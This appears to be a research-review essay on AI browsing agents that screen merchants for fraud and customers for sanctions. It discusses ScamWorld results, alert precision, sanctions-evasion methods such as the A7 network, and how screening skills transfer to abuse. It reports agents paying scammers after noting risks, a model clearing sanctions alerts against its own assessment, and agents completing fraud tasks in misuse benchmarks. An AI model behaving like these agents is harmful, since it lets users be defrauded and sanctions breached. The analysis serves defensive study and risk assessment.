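An agent that visits a scam shop may also fall for the scam. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that shop, book and manage accounts for a user. Real scam sites soon disappear, and an agent could hand real money to the fraudsters, so the team rebuilt 363 reported scam sites on its own computers. The rebuilt sites cover 26 languages and 38 methods of fraud, and the team built 53 legitimate sites for comparison.

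In each test, the agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as buying a product or booking a rental. Nothing in the request suggested fraud. Before the last step, the site always showed a clear warning sign, such as a deposit payable to a private person that did not count towards the rent. If the agent still took the last step by paying or submitting a password, it counted as deceived, even if it had expressed doubts.

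Of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell for the fewest scams (11%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the most (35%). Claude Haiku 5.5 fell for 18% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 26%. All six completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so the more cautious models were not simply failing to act. The agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Several of the six are their makers' smaller and faster models, and stronger ones might do better.

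When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a site was legitimate, they identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them. The question may have made the models more suspicious, so they may not have noticed the same risks during the original request. But in 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that it had to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a bonus of 100, and then paid. Agents that went ahead after voicing a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason, as if it covered any terms the site imposed.

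A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams lowered the rate at which agents were deceived by 24 percentage points in the three models tested with it. On tasks involving payments, the rate fell from 34% to 2%. The agents' task completion rate on legitimate sites also fell slightly, by 3 points.

ScamWorld did not include screening tasks, but its result is relevant to them. An acquirer might ask an agent only who processes a shop's payments, and the agent might name the right processor without mentioning that the shop is an obvious fraud. Adding a direct question to the SOP about whether the shop looks fraudulent would take little effort and might prevent this.

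The 97% is probably higher than an acquirer could expect on live sites. The team had to add the decisive warning sign to about half of the scam sites, because the original fraud became visible only after payment or the archived copy was incomplete. Some fake reviews and seals appeared only on the scam sites, which gave the models another clue. On a sample of 80 sites, the models pointed to such signs almost every time but explained how the fraud worked in only a third to a half of cases.

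### How many alerts are right

Even if a check were 97% accurate, most of its alerts could be wrong. Suppose an acquirer has 100,000 merchants, of which 1% are illicit. Its check flags 97% of the illicit merchants (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of the honest ones (its specificity).

- Of the 1,000 illicit merchants, the check flags 970 and misses 30.
- Of the 99,000 honest merchants, it wrongly flags 3%, or 2,970.
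- It therefore raises 3,940 alerts, of which 970, or about 25%, are right.

The share of alerts that are right is called precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of merchants that are illicit, TPR (the true positive rate) is the sensitivity, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of honest merchants that the check wrongly flags. The precision is low because there are 99 honest merchants for every illicit one, so even a low FPR produces many false alerts. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces awareness of this problem in computer security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and argues that the field still underestimates how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

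Precision can look misleadingly high on a test set with a large share of scams. Half of the sites in ScamFerret's test were scams, and at that proportion a check with 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity has 97% precision. The next table applies the published error rates to the acquirer's 100,000 merchants, again assuming that 1,000 are illicit.

| Check | Alerts | Correct alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
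| Llama-3-8B-Instruct before fine-tuning | 26,635 | 846 | 3% |
| Example with 97% sensitivity and specificity | 3,940 | 970 | 25% |
| ScamFerret, four types of scam | 2,944 | 964 | 33% |
| ScamNet | 1,520 | 956 | 63% |
| ScamFerret, shops in three languages | 1,285 | 988 | 77% |

All of these checks except the first detect about the same number of illicit merchants, but they produce very different numbers of false alarms. An acquirer benefits more from lowering the false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.5% than from raising the detection rate from 96% to 99%.

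Such low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. ScamFerret's rate for shops is based on only two false alarms among 600 legitimate sites, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. That would reduce the precision from 77% to about 45%.

Error rates also vary with the sites being screened. In ScamNet's test, Beyond Phish wrongly flagged 7.5% of legitimate shops, and only about 35% of its alerts were right. In the manual check for ScamMagnifier, about 98% of the same classifier's alerts were right. If it had wrongly flagged 7.5% of the legitimate shops there too, it would have raised some 80,000 false alarms, more than the 46,746 alerts it raised in total. One project found shops through web searches and the other through new domain registrations, which may explain part of the gap. An acquirer would have to measure the error rates on its own merchants.

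Precision also depends on the share of illicit merchants. If that share were 4% instead of 1%, the example check would have a precision of 57%. The check is therefore more useful for screening a group with many suspicious applicants than merchants who have traded honestly for years.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If the acquirer applied another check with the same error rates to the 3,940 flagged merchants, and the two checks' mistakes were independent, 1,030 alerts would remain, of which 941, or 91%, would be correct. The second check would also miss 29 scam merchants that the first had caught. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent if the same model reads the same pages both times, since it will tend to repeat its errors. A merchant ID that also appears on known scam sites is better confirmation, because it doesn't depend on how the shop looks.

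## Checking names, owners, shipments and customs records against sanctions

A bank screening for sanctioned customers can tolerate far fewer misses than an acquirer screening for fake shops. The acquirer can close a fake shop's account later, but the bank may break the law with the first payment it handles for a sanctioned customer.

### The duty to screen

When a government puts a person or company on a sanctions list, everyone under its jurisdiction usually has to freeze the target's assets and stop dealing with it. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the US freeze covers all of a listed person's property that is in the country or held by a US person. Foreign banks also have reason to follow the US lists, because those that facilitate Iran's activities may face US Treasury secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for helping a target. US and UK authorities can fine a company for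 dealing with a listed person even if it did not know it was doing so.

Sanctions screening can miss a listed person because of a small difference in spelling. In January 2026, the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) published a £160,000 penalty against Bank of Scotland. A listed customer had opened a current account with a UK passport that used a common alternative transliteration of the customer's name. According to the law firm BCLP's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence*, the bank then processed 24 payments totalling £77,383.39. OFSI (2026) found that the screening software could not match the two spellings, and that neither the bank nor an outside supplier had improved it enough to do so.

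The bank's separate automatic check for politically exposed persons, who hold prominent public positions or are close to someone who does, did raise an alert on 7 February 2023, the day before the first of these payments. The payments continued until 24 February. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) lists poor escalation and training, as well as poor screening, among the weaknesses OFSI considers in such cases. An agent that finds more matches would help little if the bank is slow to act on them.

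Most evaders do more than spell a name differently. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes their methods in *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025), a report on the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Report on Proliferation Financing & Sanctions Evasion* (2025) lists the four methods as using intermediaries, hiding beneficial owners, exploiting virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, and misusing shipping. FATF (2025) rated only 16% of the countries it has assessed as highly or substantially effective in this area.

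All four methods can keep the sanctioned name out of the records a bank sees. Checks on owners, ships and customs papers are meant to recover it. Tracing cryptocurrency is a separate field with its own tools.

### Names against lists

A name check compares a customer's name, date of birth and nationality with entries on government sanctions lists. A sanctioned person may use an alias or another spelling to avoid a match, but most differences are innocent, since an Arabic or Russian name can have many Latin spellings. Banks therefore use software that accepts approximate matches, and nearly all of its alerts are false. A level-1 analyst reviews each alert and either clears it or escalates it to an investigator.

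In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested whether open-weight models can do the level-1 analyst's job. Huyut works for a bank in Türkiye, where banks must keep their main information systems in the country and so need models that can run there. Huyut pre-registered the study by writing down the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study data.

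The watch list contained 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU lists. Huyut generated 12,200 synthetic customers to compare with it, of whom 1,200 were listed people. Their names came in six forms, with 200 customers each:

- the exact name on the list
- an alias from the list
- a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name
- a Turkish spelling of a name in Cyrillic script
- a changed word order or a missing part
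- one or two typing errors

Half of the listed people had the correct date of birth, and half had one with a small error, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers were not on the list. Some had a listed person's name but a date of birth that differed by at least five years, some had a listed person's date of birth but only a similar-looking family name, and the rest represented the general population.

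Conventional software first scored how similar the spelling of each customer's name was to names on the sanctions list, and raised an alert when the score exceeded a set threshold. For each alert, a model then received the customer's record, the full list entry and a 291-word bank policy. The policy allowed the model to clear an alert only if the dates of birth clearly conflicted or the names were really different. Small date discrepancies and spelling variants were not enough. Huyut compared the model with a simple rule that cleared an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted.

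| Method | Listed customers wrongly cleared (of 1,097) | Innocent customers sent to an investigator (of 1,653) |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 298 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 206 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 7 |

The models saved investigators time because, unlike the date rule, they could tell similar family names apart. Gemma reduced the number of innocent customers sent to an investigator by 98%. But each model cleared about 2% of the listed people.

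The table leaves out 20 listed customers whose dates of birth were faulty, and the study's official safety result depended on them. To pass the pre-registered test, a model's miss rate had to be less than 2 percentage points worse than the rule's, and all three models passed. Huyut then found that the program that generated the customers had sometimes changed a date such as the 31st to the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict. The rule correctly cleared these customers, but the test counted them as misses. The models mostly escalated them, which went against the policy but was scored as correct. Without these customers, the models' miss rates could plausibly be 2.5 to 3.2 points worse than the rule's, so the test no longer shows that the models are safe enough.

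The models failed for different reasons. DeepSeek failed mostly because it treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, which the policy prohibited. Gemma more often mistook variants of a name for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly judged that the name and date were compatible but cleared the alert anyway. A simple program could catch this error by comparing the model's assessment with its decision.

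The models caused fewer misses than the software that ran before them. That software raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, including 62 of the 200 with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, so no analyst or model would have reviewed them. Adding embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers and allow comparison across scripts, reduced the number of people missed by the software to 61. A bank with many customers whose names have such Turkish spellings would gain more from improving the name search than from using a better model to review alerts.

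The test's design also guaranteed the date rule's perfect score, because every listed customer, apart from the faulty cases, had a true or nearly true date of birth. A forged passport with a different date of birth or a wrong date on the sanctions list would make the rule fail.

Huyut suggests using a rule for dates and a model only for names, but did not test this combination. The three models are of moderate size and ran with their reasoning turned off, so stronger models may do better. If the 2% miss rate applied to a bank that had alerts for five listed people, the bank would have about a 10% chance of clearing at least one of them.

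*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested the related skill of deciding whether two records describe the same person, company or ship. The data come from OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. Its analysts' decisions about which records to merge as duplicates produced 755,540 labelled pairs from 293 sources. In one difficult pair, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have exactly the same name. Only their identity numbers, fathers' names and addresses show they are different people, and OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher gave the pair a similarity score of 0.98 out of 1.

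The next table shows some of the results as percentages. Recall is the share of true matches that a method finds, and F1 combines recall with precision.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "same" | 76.9 | 100 | 87.0 |
| Rule-based matcher | 84.5 | 99.4 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, open-weight | 98.6 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
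| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 95.5 |

As in Huyut's test, the models' advantage in Smith and colleagues' figures was that they raised fewer false alarms. They missed more true matches than the rule-based matcher, which OpenSanctions deliberately set to catch nearly everything. The matcher missed about 6 in 1,000, GPT-4o about 9, the DeepSeek model 21 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 79. These figures don't support Smith and colleagues' argument that the models' higher F1 would also mean fewer missed listings.

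Every method's F1 score is also somewhat inflated, because a third of the pairs are secondary records that OpenSanctions merged automatically, and all of these are matches. This should not change the ranking. The models' typical errors were similar to those in Huyut's study. They made mistakes on names in different scripts and treated dates one day apart as proof of different people.

### Beneficial owners and the A7 network

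Sanctions can apply to a company even if it isn't on a sanctions list. The US Treasury treats a company as blocked if listed persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or through other companies. An ownership check therefore traces the customer's owners back to the people who ultimately own it and compares each owner with the lists. The evidence is in company registers, corporate websites, news reports and leaked files. Evaders may hide an owner behind a nominee, a relative or a series of companies in different countries.

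Public records cover only part of what these checks require. In August 2026, the United States ended beneficial-ownership reporting for US companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Some foreign companies must still report their owners, but only those who are not US persons, according to the consultancy BDO. The reports were not public, so a browsing agent could not have read them, but investigators have lost a source that could have confirmed an agent's findings.

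The same business may also use several names. The US Treasury describes a Dubai exchange house that acted as a front for an Iranian bank, held tens of millions of dollars for it in early 2026, and also traded under the names of two petroleum companies. Huyut mentions a 2026 benchmark by Harshit Gupta on linking companies in the same corporate family. The main difficulty was finding the right records to compare, since related companies often have different names. An agent that searches registers for shared directors and addresses could help find those records.

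The Russian payment network A7 uses intermediaries to separate a payment from the person behind it. The UK's National Crime Agency's *A7 Sanctions Evasion Mechanism* (2026) reports that the convicted fraudster Ilan Shor established A7 in 2024 with Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank. A Russian client who needs to pay a foreign supplier buys a promissory note from A7. One of A7's shell companies abroad, which the agency calls sub-agents, then pays the supplier with money that is already outside Russia. A7 also produces a false invoice to explain the payment.

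The supplier's bank sees only a foreign trading company paying a bill. MLex's *A7 Network uses 'constellation' of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports that A7 has hundreds of sub-agents, which let it operate without sanctioned customers appearing in the payment chain. Even a perfect name check would find nothing until a government added the sub-agent to a sanctions list.

The network's size is uncertain. A7 says it had processed $91.5 billion in payments by January 2026, equal to about 13% of Russia's foreign trade transactions in 2025. The US Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), attributes just over $17 billion to the sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026. A7 may have exaggerated to attract clients, or the investigators may have found only some of its payments.

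On 1 October 2026, the Treasury sanctioned A7 as a significant transnational criminal organisation. The Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, also proposed a rule that would prohibit fund transfers involving A7's sub-agents. To comply, a bank would have to recognise sub-agents that are not yet on any list.

The National Crime Agency has published warning signs for this purpose. A browsing agent could check several of them:

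- The company's website has generic stock photos and hardly any details about its staff.
- Little information is available about its owners and directors.
- An invoice is for goods that the supplier does not usually sell.

Other signs appear only in a bank's own records. For example, a company with a short history may make many large payments to firms in unrelated industries, or its staff may use a VPN, which hides where they are. An agent that reads only public pages would miss these, so it has to work alongside the bank's payment monitoring.

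The public signs are also weak evidence. A7 creates websites and email addresses for its sub-agents, and can improve them if banks start rejecting poor ones. Many honest small traders have bad websites with stock photos, and the agency warns that no single sign is proof.

### Ship movements and routes

Shipping papers show which ship carried the goods, from where, to where and when. An investigator compares them with the ship's recorded movements and checks the ship and its owner against sanctions lists. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and tracking websites publish these signals, so much of the evidence is public.

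A sanctions evader may want to hide who owns a ship, where it loaded its cargo or where the cargo went. The crew can stop broadcasting the ship's position, broadcast a false one or take on cargo from another ship at sea. The US Treasury has targeted the vessels and companies of the "shadow fleet" that sustains Iran's illicit oil trade.

An agent can easily collect a ship's port calls. In one RiskWebWorld task, for example, the agent looks up a ship's last port and destination. But that task identifies the ship by name, and owners can rename ships. The ship's seven-digit International Maritime Organization number is a safer identifier because it stays with the hull. The destination is also weak evidence because the crew enters it by hand. An agent may therefore copy both the last port and the destination correctly and still help confirm a false story.

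Ordinary software can test whether a ship's reported route was possible. Suppose records show that a ship called at two ports 3,000 nautical miles apart within 48 hours. The ship would have needed to average more than 60 knots, over twice the speed of a fast container ship, so at least one of the records must be wrong. The agent would collect the ports and times, and perhaps look for an explanation, such as two ships with the same name.

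A gap in the signals is harder to interpret, because the crew may have turned off the transmitter or the ship may have been out of range. Satellite images can sometimes show which happened, but an agent limited to free tracking websites may not have access to them. The published tests also show little about how well models identify ships. Only 7,550 of the pairs in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, or 1%, compare two vessels, and the reported scores combine all record types.

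### Customs declarations and goods codes

A customs declaration names the sender and recipient and gives the goods' value, weight, origin and classification code. The first six digits of the code come from the Harmonized System, which most countries use. An investigator can compare the declaration with the invoice, the manufacturer's product page and the lists of goods that need an export licence.

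Product pages and control lists are public, but customs declarations are mostly confidential. Some customs websites show the status of a declaration to anyone who has its number. Banks see some of the paperwork when they finance trade. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert Highlighting Risks* gives examples of this paperwork, including end-use certificates, which state who will use the goods and for what, and export documents and payment messages that name the other parties. The alert gives banks 22 warning signs of export-control evasion.

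The evader hides what the goods are, who will use them or where they will go next. The US Treasury's (2026) assessment of proliferation-financing risks describes illicit purchases of dual-use goods for weapons programmes and names North Korea and Iran as the main threats. When the trading company orders electronic components for a sanctioned manufacturer, the exporter's declaration may be entirely accurate, but it lists the trading company as the recipient and doesn't mention a later sale.

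Customs audits, the easiest type of task in RiskWebWorld, mainly required looking up a declaration and its clearance status. A correct answer shows whether the declaration exists, which would expose a crude forgery, but not whether the goods in the container match the description.

An agent could do more by opening the manufacturer's page for a component, finding out what the part does, and checking whether the code, price and weight are plausible. It could also check whether the supplier normally sells such parts, which might expose some of A7's false invoices. The goods code alone is rarely enough to determine whether an export is legal, because the control lists often depend on technical performance, and two chips with the same code may not both need a licence.

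Agreement between documents is also limited evidence if the same person wrote them all. An agent should therefore give more weight to sources the trader does not control, such as the manufacturer's data sheet or the carrier's tracking page.

Exporters may have to make more of these judgements alone. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that the US Department of Commerce is emphasising enforcement of export controls and engaging less with industry.

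### An opponent who adapts

In the two studies on names, models received complete records as text and made one decision about each. Neither study tested a browsing agent, which in a real investigation also has to find the records, judge whether they are reliable and decide when to stop looking. Errors at any of these stages can lead to a missed match, so the overall miss rate may be higher than in the studies.

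A more serious gap is that nobody in these tests was trying to avoid detection. Huyut used fixed rules to generate name variants that represent ordinary spelling differences and typing errors. Smith and colleagues state that robustness against sanctions evasion is outside the scope of their benchmark. The way they selected pairs also removed records with no shared names, identifiers or other searchable details. A sanctioned person who acts through a new company with a new director would therefore not appear in the test as a difficult case.

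A7 first relied heavily on companies in Kyrgyzstan, including a state-linked trading company that went into liquidation in February 2026. By August 2025, 78% of its transactions went through Chinese jurisdictions, and it has since opened offices in Nigeria and Zimbabwe. A model that learned to associate A7 with Kyrgyz companies would have become less useful within months.

Researchers could test an agent on companies that governments later put on a sanctions list. They would give it only the evidence that was public before each listing, then count how many of these companies it flagged and how many similar but honest ones. This would be more realistic than matching known names, though it would include only evaders whom the authorities eventually caught.

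### Agents in banks and payment companies

Huyut cites three studies in which financial firms describe language-model systems they use for related work. One processes KYC documents, another reviews name alerts and can take in new rules while running, and the third matches names in identity data. All three studies rely on proprietary data, so outsiders cannot check their error rates. These systems work with names and documents the firm already has, whereas Ant International's browsing agents come closer to the kind of investigation that might uncover a hidden owner or a false invoice.

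From July 2027, EU rules will let banks use AI systems to help decide whether to accept or keep a customer, but only with "meaningful human intervention". Customers will be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

Huyut points out that this may conflict with the main reason for using a model, which is to save time by clearing alerts that no human will then see. Any listed person the model misses will be among the cleared alerts. Huyut therefore recommends that human reviewers sample from those, since investigators will look at the escalated ones anyway.

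## Which screening abilities carry over to abuse

A screening agent opens pages, types and clicks like any other browsing agent, so most of its abilities could also help a fraudster. But fraud and sanctions evasion require things a browser cannot supply, such as stolen cards, shell companies, cooperative people and ways to move money, so an agent helps a criminal most when browsing is the hard part of the crime.

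*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists defensive abilities that inherently help attackers too. For example, a program that finds security holes in a company's own software also finds them in other companies' software. The table below lists the screening abilities that carry over to abuse in the same way.

| Ability | Protective use | Abusive counterpart | What the abuser still lacks |
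|---|---|---|---|
| Searching registers | Find out who owns and runs an applicant | A fraudster collects details of a real company in order to impersonate it. | The company's documents and bank account, and a person who can pass an identity check |
| Reading merchant pages | Find forbidden goods and contradictions | A fraudster looks through many shops for poorly defended ones. | Stolen cards, and knowledge of the fraud controls that no page shows |
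| Filling in forms | Query a register, courier or customs site | A fraudster applies for many accounts under false names. | Identities that survive KYC checks, and bank accounts to receive the money |
| Completing a checkout | See who processes a shop's payments | A card thief tries stolen cards in many shops. | The cards, and people to receive and resell the goods |
| Passing obstacles | Reach evidence behind a pop-up or verification barrier | An unwelcome visitor enters a site that tries to keep automated visitors out. | Everything else the scheme needs once inside |
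| Comparing records | Find an invoice that does not fit the shipment | A sanctions evader looks for contradictions in false papers before a bank does. | Shell companies, willing directors and carriers, and influence over independent records |

### How much each ability helps an abuser

Registers and merchant pages are mostly public, and a person can look up one company in a few minutes. An agent saves time when someone wants to look up thousands, but it rarely finds what an abuser lacks. The A7 payment network, for instance, relied on hundreds of foreign companies, their bank accounts and a sanctioned state bank. An agent that reads registers could have supplied none of these. Merchant pages also reveal little about a shop's defenses, because the card issuer and the payment company run many of their fraud checks out of sight.

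Filling in forms carries over more directly, because the agent performs the same actions whether it is typing a tracking number into a courier's site or a false name into an application. Chen and colleagues gave the agents in RiskWebWorld standing instructions that list "automating form submissions" among the things the agent does well. These instructions follow those of the open-source browser framework. The fraudster's difficulty comes after the form, when a bank or payment company asks for identity documents.

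That difficulty could shrink if agents get their own means of payment. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents that trade and pay, points out that KYC rules assume a human account holder. When an agent controls a digital wallet, it is unclear whether the customer is the person who deployed it, the model's provider or the developer of the software around it. Money launderers could exploit this by passing funds through a series of agents. The review proposes requiring whoever deploys an agent to pass a KYC check first, which would leave the fraudster with the same difficulty. In early 2026, several of the technical standards for these payments were still drafts.

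An agent's browsing comes closest to the crime at checkout, because a card thief has to enter card details somewhere. But ScamMagnifier's checkout tool already reached the payment pages of thousands of shops without a language model. The thief also needs valid card numbers, and card issuers can block a card after suspicious attempts.

Of the abilities used in screening, getting past obstacles is useful for the widest range of abuse. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, lists circumventing access controls as a possible misuse of browsing agents, along with phishing and the mass collection of personal data. Its tasks mostly involve searching and comparing, and avoid purchases and form submissions. However, training an agent to screen does not necessarily make it much better at getting past obstacles. When Chen and colleagues prepared the RISK training data, they removed redundant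 and failed steps, such as repeated attempts to get past a slider CAPTCHA, so that the model would not learn bad habits.

Comparing records is the most specialised of the six abilities and is of little use against a stranger's shop. It is more useful to people who want to check their own false documents, which is the same task the developers built the agent to do.

### Evidence that the skill transfers

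RISK provides the best evidence that screening skill is general browsing skill. Chen and colleagues tested their small model on recorded web tasks unrelated to risk, from a general collection called OS-Genesis. The model scored 32.2% before training and 62.3% afterwards, beating OpenAI's GPT-4o (55.3%) and a general Qwen model ten times its size (50.0%).

Besides the screening data, Chen and colleagues used 3,570 general examples that teach a model to find the right element on a page. These can explain very little of the gain, because the team describes adding them in the reinforcement stage, after supervised training had already brought the model to 61.5%. About 29 of the 30 percentage points gained therefore came from imitating screening tasks.

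Training on those tasks may have taught the model to operate the browser framework more than to navigate websites. All the models in the comparison had to use Ant's prompts and action format, which the untrained model handled badly. This distinction hardly matters to an abuser who uses the same open-source framework, but it does matter when comparing the trained model with larger general ones, which need less help with the format. The test also compared the model's actions with recorded ones, so a score of 62.3% does not mean that it would finish 62.3% of such tasks on live websites.

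Transfer to abuse is plausible because the training examples contain little that is specific to screening. Searching Google, clicking on something and ending the task account for 78% of the examples.

None of this tested an agent on abuse. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone, using tasks in 27 commercial apps based on cases of misuse from laws, official disclosures and news reports. The agents received plain instructions, without any tricks to get around refusals. In one test, they had to reproduce 144 recorded tasks step by step, and almost every agent did best on online fraud. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open-weight model trained to operate screens, completed 68% of the fraud tasks and 49% of all tasks.

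Sun and colleagues explain that many fraud tasks consist of ordinary actions, such as sending a message or posting contact details. Manipulating reviews and mass-reporting a competitor were harder because they required going through several menus. So an agent can assist with fraud without being good at it, as long as the fraudulent step looks like normal use of an app.

The results may not carry over fully to browsers. Websites can detect automation through signals that a phone agent does not produce, and the tasks did not include opening a merchant account or moving money. In the tests on real phones, a human reviewer stopped the final harmful action, so those tests show that agents can reach that point but not that a fraud would have succeeded.

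A better test would give a screening agent both legitimate tasks and their abusive counterparts. *SafeArena* (2025) similarly tests general browsing agents on 250 harmful and 250 safe tasks in controlled copies of websites. Its harmful tasks include fraud, but a version for screening would also need company registers, customs records and shops with hidden merchant accounts.

### What a screening agent adds

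If the skill is general, a general-purpose agent should already have it, so releasing a screening agent may add little. RiskWebWorld supports this objection. The three best general models completed 47–49% of its tasks without training in screening, whereas the small model that Chen and colleagues trained on similar tasks completed only 36.4%. An abuser with enough computing power would do better to download the best open-weight general model than to look for a small screening agent.

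Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the web agent in Ant's working system was Qwen3.5-397B, a general open-weight model, running on the open-source framework with a modified prompt and set of actions. An outsider could build a similar agent without obtaining anything from Ant except its SOPs and data.

The objection is about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure it against a baseline, which may be existing technology, closed models or another reference point. They propose six steps for assessing it, which can be applied to a card thief who wants to find weakly defended shops:

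1. **Identify the threat.** The thief has stolen card numbers and limited technical skill, and wants a list of shops to try.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** The thief can already browse by hand, buy a list from other criminals or run a checkout script.
3. **Look at existing defences.** Shops limit repeated attempts, card issuers block suspicious payments, and acquirers monitor their merchants.
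4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** A browsing agent copes with unfamiliar shops better than a script does, but a screening agent is not clearly better at this than a general one.
5. **Consider how easily defenders can respond.** The defences in step 3 work the same way whether a person, a script or an agent enters the card number, though they may have to handle more attempts.
6. **State the uncertainties.** The main one is how many thieves are held back by a lack of time or skill, and not by a lack of valid cards.

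The added risk depends heavily on the baseline. Browsing agents as a group could add considerable risk compared with a person working by hand, because they reduce the labour. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GUI-Owl took 58 seconds per task on a consumer graphics card, and a person took 78. At those speeds, 1,000 tasks would take a computer about 16 hours, unattended, and a person almost 22 hours of continuous work. The same tasks would cost about $215 with Gemini-3.1-Pro, a hosted model. A screening agent adds much less risk when the baseline is a general agent that anyone can already download.

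Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six omitted or only partly covered some of its steps. They also note that getting information may not be the main obstacle to a crime, so intervening at a later stage may be more effective. In payment fraud, banks and payment companies check identities and move money at these later stages.

Judging each tool only against what is already available can miss a gradual rise in risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if its abilities are already easy to get elsewhere, but warns that small increases accumulate over successive releases. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase would be 63%, although no single release looked serious. A developer of screening agents should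 therefore also compare the current risk with that of a few years ago.

Also, the marginal risk is low only for the browsing skill. No general model contains a company's SOPs, verdicts or merchant account records, so an abuser who obtained them would gain something new.

### Who can afford to fail

An unreliable agent may still be useful to an abuser. Suppose an agent succeeds on 49% of websites, about the best overall score in RiskWebWorld, and someone runs it on 1,000 of them. An abuser looking for any suitable targets can use the 490 successes and ignore the rest, but a screener who has to check every site still has 510 unresolved cases.

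Attackers in computer security have the same advantage. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* argues that they can tolerate errors and try again, while defenders need reliable systems. Defenders are also slow to install patches, taking an average of 471 days in hospitals. Screeners can act faster, since an acquirer can close a merchant's account within days.

The comparison of 490 with 510 can mislead because it treats a hit as a finished crime, while an abuser may need several steps to work in succession. If a scheme needed three independent steps, each with a 49% chance of success, it would work on only about 118 of the 1,000 sites.

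Agents in RiskWebWorld tended to fail where a site blocked them or scattered the evidence over many pages. The abuser's 490 hits would therefore be mostly the easy sites, which a simpler tool might also have handled. Success rates also vary by task, and the best model completed only 39% of the payment-channel tasks.

An abuser may also be unable to tell which results are correct. A successful payment shows that the result was right, but a list of 1,000 supposedly weak shops could contain hundreds of mistakes, and checking them takes time. The screener has a similar problem. If the agent reports its failures, the 510 cases go to an analyst and the agent has still saved almost half the work. If it gives confident wrong answers instead, some of the 510 will look resolved.

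A failed attempt can also hurt the abuser. A site may block the agent's network address, a bank may cancel a stolen card, and a rejected application may draw attention to a false identity. Sanctions evaders have the most to lose because they often have only one shipment or a few carefully prepared companies. When there are several checks, the screener can miss a false invoice more than once and still catch it. If the invoice had to pass three independent checks, each with a 49% chance of exposing it, it would get through all three only 13% of the time.

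The improvement in agents since RiskWebWorld may have helped screeners at least as much as abusers, provided that both use the newer models. If the success rate rose from 49% to 90% on 1,000 tasks each, the abuser's successes would increase by 84%, from 490 to 900, and the screener's unresolved cases would fall by 80%, from 510 to 100.

Experiments in computer security do not show a clear advantage for attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in contests where teams attack each other's computers while keeping their own running. When the scoring required defenders to keep their services available, the agents were nearly equally successful at attack and defence.

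*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) also provides some evidence from real software. It studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to a model that finds software flaws. Compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. But these defenders had a powerful tool before most attackers did. Screeners do not have that head start if general browsing agents are already good enough for abuse.

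### Three abusers

Whether a safeguard works depends on who is using the agent and what that person controls. Three cases cover most of the possibilities.

**The outsider on a hosted model** uses an agent whose developer can train it to refuse, monitor its use and close the account. In Sun and colleagues' tests on real phones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 76% of the harmful tasks and completed 6%. Gemini-3.1-Pro refused only 14% and completed 86%, so a hosted model may still carry out most harmful requests. The developer may also be unable to recognise abuse. Kapoor and colleagues describe this problem for software that looks for security flaws, since looking for flaws is not in itself misuse. A request to find out who processes a shop's payments is just as ambiguous.

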